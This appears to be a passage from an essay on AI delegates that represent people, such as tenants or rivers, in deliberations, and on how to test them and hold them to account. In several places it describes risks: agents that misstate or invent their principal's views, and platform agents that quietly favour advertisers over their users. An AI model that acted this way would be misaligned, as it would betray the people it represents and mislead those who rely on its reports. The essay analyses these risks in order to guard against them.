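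Agreement between the two agents, however, would prove little, because agents running on similar models agree easily, as Flechtner's groups did, and may share the same mistake about wetlands. Someone also has to decide how many agents take part. Having three agents for different fish and one for all the birds would bias the discussion toward the fish from the start.

Like an AI, human guardians can't ask a river what it needs, but they answer to people who have a long relationship with it. The Whanganui tribes, who regard their river as an ancestor, can tell the guardian they nominated that he or she has misunderstood the river's needs. Some organisations have adopted a similar role by contract. In the Zoöp model, described by Participedia, a "Speaker for the Living" represents other forms of life in the organisation's decisions.

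Some advocates of multispecies democracy dislike having humans as go-betweens. Powell (2025) notes that the arguments for human proxies fit awkwardly with the movement's aim of challenging human-centred politics. Using an AI doesn't avoid this difficulty, because it learned about rivers from human writing and takes its instructions from humans.

An AI would probably be more useful as a guardian's assistant than as a replacement. It could read every planning application, look up the records, and set out the best case for the fish and the best case for the birds. The guardian would then decide what to say on the river's behalf and sign it. The guardian might still choose wrongly between the fish and the birds, but the people who nominated him or her could demand an explanation and nominate somebody else next time.

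## How could a delegate be checked and held to account?

The tenant can switch her agent off, but first she has to find out that it got something wrong. Unlike a river, she can say what she thinks, and most ways of checking a delegate depend on the represented party being able to do so.

### Questions the agent has not seen

Before the agent joins any meeting, its developer can test it on answers the tenant has given but the agent hasn't seen. If she answers 40 questions about the building, for example, the developer can give the agent 30 of her answers and have it predict the other ten. This catches an agent that can only repeat what she told it. The ten questions have to resemble the committee's business, because an agent that predicts her well on one subject may do little better than guess on another.

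The developer also has to score the predictions person by person. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real person in a survey of 28 European countries. They compared each synthetic respondent's answers to 15 attitude questions with the real person's answers and with the typical answers for someone with the same profile. Answers from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correlated at 0.59 with the typical answers but only 0.28 with the real person's. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26. Real people's answers correlated at just 0.44 with the typical answers for their profile, so the models gave more typical answers than the people they stood for.

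Both are small models from 2025 that had no interviews to draw on, so a delegate that had interviewed its principal should do better. But a developer who checked only average answers would have been satisfied with these two. One of the 19 studies in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy on averages can differ from accuracy on individuals. It asked people and their digital twins to rate how badly six forms of online tracking and advertising violated their privacy. On average, the twins ranked the six in nearly the same order as the people did (a rank correlation of 0.88), but each twin's ratings had almost no relationship with those of the person it represented.

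The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has proposed a standard version of the test for groups. CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* gives a model a profile, such as American women aged 18 to 25 who live in cities, and some of that group's past answers. The model might be told that 70% of them find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable. It then predicts what percentage will choose each answer to a new question, such as one about bonds with chatbots. A scorer compares the prediction with real survey results from CIP's Global Dialogues, which take place every two months, according to Agnew, CIP's research director. One aim is to find out which communities models systematically misrepresent.

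That would be a good test for an agent that speaks as "a subtenant", but a poor one for the tenant's own agent. A model could correctly predict that 70% of renters like her oppose an increase and still be wrong about her own view. However, CIP also presents the framework as a reason for individuals to trust their own agents.

### Swapping the profile

An agent can also get an unseen question right because most people would give the same answer. To check whether it is using the tenant's notes, the developer can run it again with a neighbour's notes in place of hers. If the agent writes the same thing about the roof whoever's notes it has, the committee is reading the model's default answer.

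*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) reports a large test of this kind with 14 models and two American surveys. Each model received eight of a respondent's earlier answers and a demographic record, which came from that respondent, another respondent chosen at random, the census or an invented persona. The respondent's own record added little to the predictions of individual answers, but it improved comparisons between groups. However, when the researchers sorted the predicted answers by the record in the prompt, the differences between groups depended more on that record than on the person who had supplied the earlier answers.

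So swapping profiles can expose an agent that ignores its principal, but an agent whose output changes with the profile may still be stereotyping her. The models in this study kept the differences between groups in circumstances such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin.

The choice of replacement also matters, because if the developer swaps the tenant's notes on rent for someone else's notes on football, the output will get worse whether or not the agent was using anything personal. *Less Is Personal* (2026) therefore includes a stricter control that replaces a user's record with another user's record on similar content.

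The same test can show which personal details an agent doesn't need. In one of the samples that Wang and colleagues used, four demographic details singled out 0.1% of respondents, eight earlier answers singled out 18%, and the two together singled out 90%. If removing the tenant's age and religion doesn't change the agent's accuracy, its developer has no good reason to include them.

### Drafts, sources and questions

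Once the meeting starts, the agent could post only what the tenant has approved. She would catch a wrong figure or an opinion she doesn't hold. But approving drafts uses up much of the time she hoped to save, and a well-written draft may convince her that it expresses her own view. Shutaro Aoyama, who helped build a tool for working out one's views before a discussion, calls this danger "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience) in an essay quoted in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026).

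She also learns little about how the whole exchange went by approving messages one at a time. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, some people who liked having an agent still thought it placated the others too readily, though each of its messages may have been accurate.

She could check a draft faster if every claim in it linked to the part of the interview behind it. If the agent wrote that the lift is broken, she could click through to where she said so. The message about the roof would have no link, so the committee could see that it was a guess. Low and colleagues suggest something similar for Habermolt, where an agent's memory is a single block of free text. They would split it into units that a user can inspect, edit and trace to the contributions each one shaped. They had not built this when they reported, so it is unclear whether people who ignored a weekly email would follow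 links.

Software can easily confirm that a quotation is in the interview, but it is harder to confirm that the quotation supports the claim. Suppose the tenant said, "I'd pay a bit more if they fixed the lift first." A claim that she would pay more could link to that sentence and still misrepresent her by leaving out the condition. A model might also write a claim based on its prior expectations and attach a passage afterwards. The developer could test for this by deleting the passage and running the agent again, since a claim that depended on the passage should change. Links don't reveal omissions, so the tenant would also need a list of the passages the agent never used.

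The agent could also ask her when it is unsure, but it needs a way to detect its own uncertainty. One method is to run the model several times and treat disagreement between the runs as doubt. The results of Suchecki and Florès suggest that this would miss many of the cases in which the agent should ask. When they generated answers repeatedly for the same persona, the answers matched the individual poorly, yet they varied only 12% as much as real people's answers do after accounting for their profiles.

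A missing link is probably a better signal, though it could lead to a lot of questions. Based on Park and colleagues' figures, an agent that asked whenever its interview held no direct answer would refer about nine in ten survey questions to its principal, and one that asked only when it had no relevant evidence would still refer about half. Most people would tire of either, so the agent might have to ask only about matters that could change the tenant's rent and stay silent on the rest.

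### How many contributions to review

After one meeting or a year of meetings, an organiser can pick delegates' contributions at random and ask the people represented whether each one was accurate. If 5% of contributions misstate the principal, a review of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of finding no misstatements. The organiser needs to review 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

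| Share of contributions that misstate the principal | Chance that 20 reviews find none | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |

Finding no mistakes can be falsely reassuring. Even if 14% of contributions were wrong, 20 reviews would turn up no mistakes about one time in twenty. The table's figures apply only if people notice every mistake. If they notice half, the organiser needs 119 reviews instead of 59.

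The tenant doesn't need much sampling, because she can read everything her own agent wrote. Habermolt's agents, for example, had posted about 15 opinions each. An organiser may be responsible for thousands of opinions, and only the principals know what they think, so it makes sense to ask 59 of them about one contribution each. Few of Habermolt's users ever corrected anything, so many of the people asked probably won't answer. If one in ten replied, the organiser would have to ask about 590 people to get 59 replies, and those who replied might not be typical.

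Random review gives a fair estimate of how often agents go wrong, but it will usually miss a rare, disastrous mistake. An organiser could also have people check the riskiest contributions, as Habermolt does through its weekly email, as long as those results are kept separate from the random sample. The organiser should also look at who the errors affect. An overall error rate of 5% could mean that half of what agents post for one principal in ten is wrong, with no errors for the rest.

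When a principal finds a mistake, it has to be corrected in every discussion it reached. Links between notes and contributions would help here too, because the system could flag everything that relied on a changed note. Low and colleagues also suggest asking users whether the agent got it wrong or they have changed their minds. If the agent got the tenant's view of the roof wrong, its earlier posts about the roof need correcting, whereas if she has changed her mind, they were right when it wrote them. A binding vote is harder to undo, so the committee might treat the result as provisional for a few days and count again if a principal objects.

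### Whether a view survives the summary

Decision-makers often read only a summary, so a correct contribution may never reach them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a Stanford study, tested how well AI summaries cover minority opinions. General-purpose models were poor judges of this, so the researchers trained a small model on people's ratings. That model's scores correlated with human scores at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best judge.

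They then collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes life, and asked each person whether most people in the country would disagree with them. Models summarised all the opinions on a question, and the trained judge scored from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each one. With every model, people who said they were in a minority got lower scores than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When they split the opinions at random into groups of unequal size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority doesn't explain the difference.

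They also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and these had lower scores too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two minorities shared fewer than 10% of their members. Many people who saw themselves as a minority had said fairly ordinary things, and many with unusual arguments (one thought tariffs would restart conversations about race) didn't know they were unusual. An organiser who protects only those who call themselves a minority will therefore miss most of the unusual arguments.

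The gap of 0.08 is slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models in the study's main comparison, which was 0.07. The judge is the weaker point, because its scores agree only moderately with people's and it may score unusual opinions low if few appeared in its training data. Ratings from the minority participants themselves would settle whether it does. Stanford's abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also reports a bias from the order in which a model reads the opinions, though the full text reports no meaningful effect. An organiser can check for this bias with little effort by shuffling the opinions and summarising them again.

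The tenants' committee could use a simpler check. Before the meeting, each principal lists the points she most wants on record, and afterwards she looks for them in the minutes. If the broken lift isn't mentioned, she will notice. A point in the minutes may still lose the vote, and it should lose if most tenants disagree with it.

### When the principal is a group

When a delegate speaks for "a subtenant" rather than a particular person, the organiser has nobody to send its contribution back to for review. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) addresses a similar problem with the simulated populations that officials may use to predict how real ones will respond to a policy. It argues that officials should not treat simulations of marginalised people as neutral technical findings, simulate a population that took no part in the work, or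 use a simulation that nobody is accountable for.

On neutrality, they worry that a guess about a poor or excluded group gains authority once it enters an official record, and that later studies may treat it as an established baseline. Past data can't show whether the guess is right, because the data partly reflect how authorities have treated the group. They want developers to test simulations against what the community reports, and they count any divergence as a failure of the model. That seems too strict, because subtenants will disagree with one another and people's accounts of themselves don't always match what they do.

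Luo and colleagues want the people concerned to help choose a simulation's scenarios and the outcomes to measure, not only comment at the end. Those people should also get the results in plain language and a formal chance to contest them. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose its scenarios and who validated it, and the commissioning body should not control the validation. Otherwise the developer, the commissioning body and the policymaker can each blame the others. American discrimination law would be of little help, because it requires a decision traceable to an identifiable party. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish, and keep up to date, a report on how they built and tested each simulation and how officials have used it.

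Luo and colleagues point out that an accurate simulation can be dangerous too. A model of how immigrants behave could help a government design better services or deport people more effectively. The tenant faces a similar risk on a smaller scale, because a landlord who got hold of her agent could keep trying offers on it until he found the highest rent she would accept.

These safeguards need staff who can carry them out. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI in deliberation.

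### Who pays for a mistake

By law, a human agent, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, must stay within the authority the principal gave and put the principal's interests first. In common-law countries, a deal the principal never authorised can still bind her if she led the other side to believe her agent had the authority to make it. She can then try to recover her loss from the agent.

The law governing human agents only partly fits software. Suppose the tenant sets a limit of 3% on a rent increase and her AI agent accepts 5%. If she had told the landlord to deal with the agent, a court might well hold her to the 5%. Blaming the program is unlikely to work. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made an airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the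 tenant can't sue her agent, which has no money and is not a legal person. She would have to pursue the company that supplied it, whose terms of service may limit what she can claim.

If the agent misstates her view of the roof in a discussion, she may have no financial loss to claim for, but the error damages her standing and the quality of the decision. Low and colleagues think misrepresentation would mainly harm the legitimacy of democratic processes rather than individual users, and that those affected might never see the harm.

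The supplier may also have interests of its own. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, contrast a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer should, with a go-between, who deals with both and may work for neither. They expect most agents to become self-interested go-betweens, because the companies that dominate search, shopping and social media already have the users and the data. Such an agent might steer people towards advertisers. After years of conversations, it would also know so much about its user that switching to a rival would mean starting again, which would weaken the tenant's threat to delete it.

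An agent negotiating for a tenant could predict the tenant's views perfectly and still concede a little more to landlords who advertise with its maker. Tests on unseen questions would probably not catch this. A tester would have to keep the tenant the same, change the landlord, and compare the deals.

Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates" instead, which would act only for their users and run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. They want governments to fund open models and computing power, and regulators to stop platforms from blocking these agents. Each agent would carry credentials that list its capabilities and tools and link it to a person or company that can be held accountable. The credentials could also certify that the agent has a fiduciary duty, or duty of loyalty, to its user. Digital clearinghouses would monitor agents for collusion and manipulation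 and give people some recourse. Users could also tell their agents to deal only with agents of equal ability, which might protect people with cheaper models from the worse prices they tend to get.

The proposal would mainly reduce conflicts of interest. Kapoor and colleagues accept that nobody has solved how to make an agent loyal, that many people may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, and that a company that starts by building advocates could later change direction. They argue that even partial progress would be an improvement. But owning an agent doesn't change what its model has learned, so an agent that runs on the tenant's laptop and that only she controls could still invent her opinion of the roof.

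### Work that citizens might keep

Every check that relies on the tenant assumes that she knows what she thinks and can judge an argument. Chwalisz and colleagues, writing for DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, fear that delegates would weaken those abilities. They compare these abilities to muscles, which need exercise, and list seven: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. Someone who sends a delegate exercises none of them, so on this view even a delegate that never made a mistake would leave its principal less able to take part.

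Chwalisz and colleagues accept automating transcription and translation, which takes away almost nothing that participants would learn from. Automating a first summary takes away some practice, but it may be worth doing if people can question and rewrite the result. At a 40-person, seven-language assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, software gave each participant a summary in their own language after a facilitator had reviewed it. Chwalisz and colleagues want people to continue making sense of a discussion, guiding it and listening to those affected by a decision. They say testimony from people whose lives the law had changed was among the most consequential moments of the Irish assembly on abortion, and they doubt that a generated persona could have had the same effect.

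Their test is whether people keep an ability once the tool is taken away, as people who practise with an abacus keep their arithmetic. They cite a study in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading lowered people's performance once the help stopped. They acknowledge that few deliberative tools have been tested this way. Much of their case therefore rests on reasoning about what each tool does in people's place.

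The argument is most convincing for people who would otherwise have come. The tenant is at work and would get no practice anyway, so she loses little by sending an agent, and might gain some practice from a good account of the discussion. A neighbour who stays at home because his agent can go instead does lose practice. The committee could accept agents only from people who can't attend, or ask everyone to write down their own position first. Cartographer, a tool Aoyama helped to build, is used in a similar way at assemblies in Japan. After an expert has spoken, participants answer its questions about what they think and what they don't yet understand, then take their answers into a small group. A tenant who had done that exercise would also be more likely to notice when her agent was wrong about the roof.
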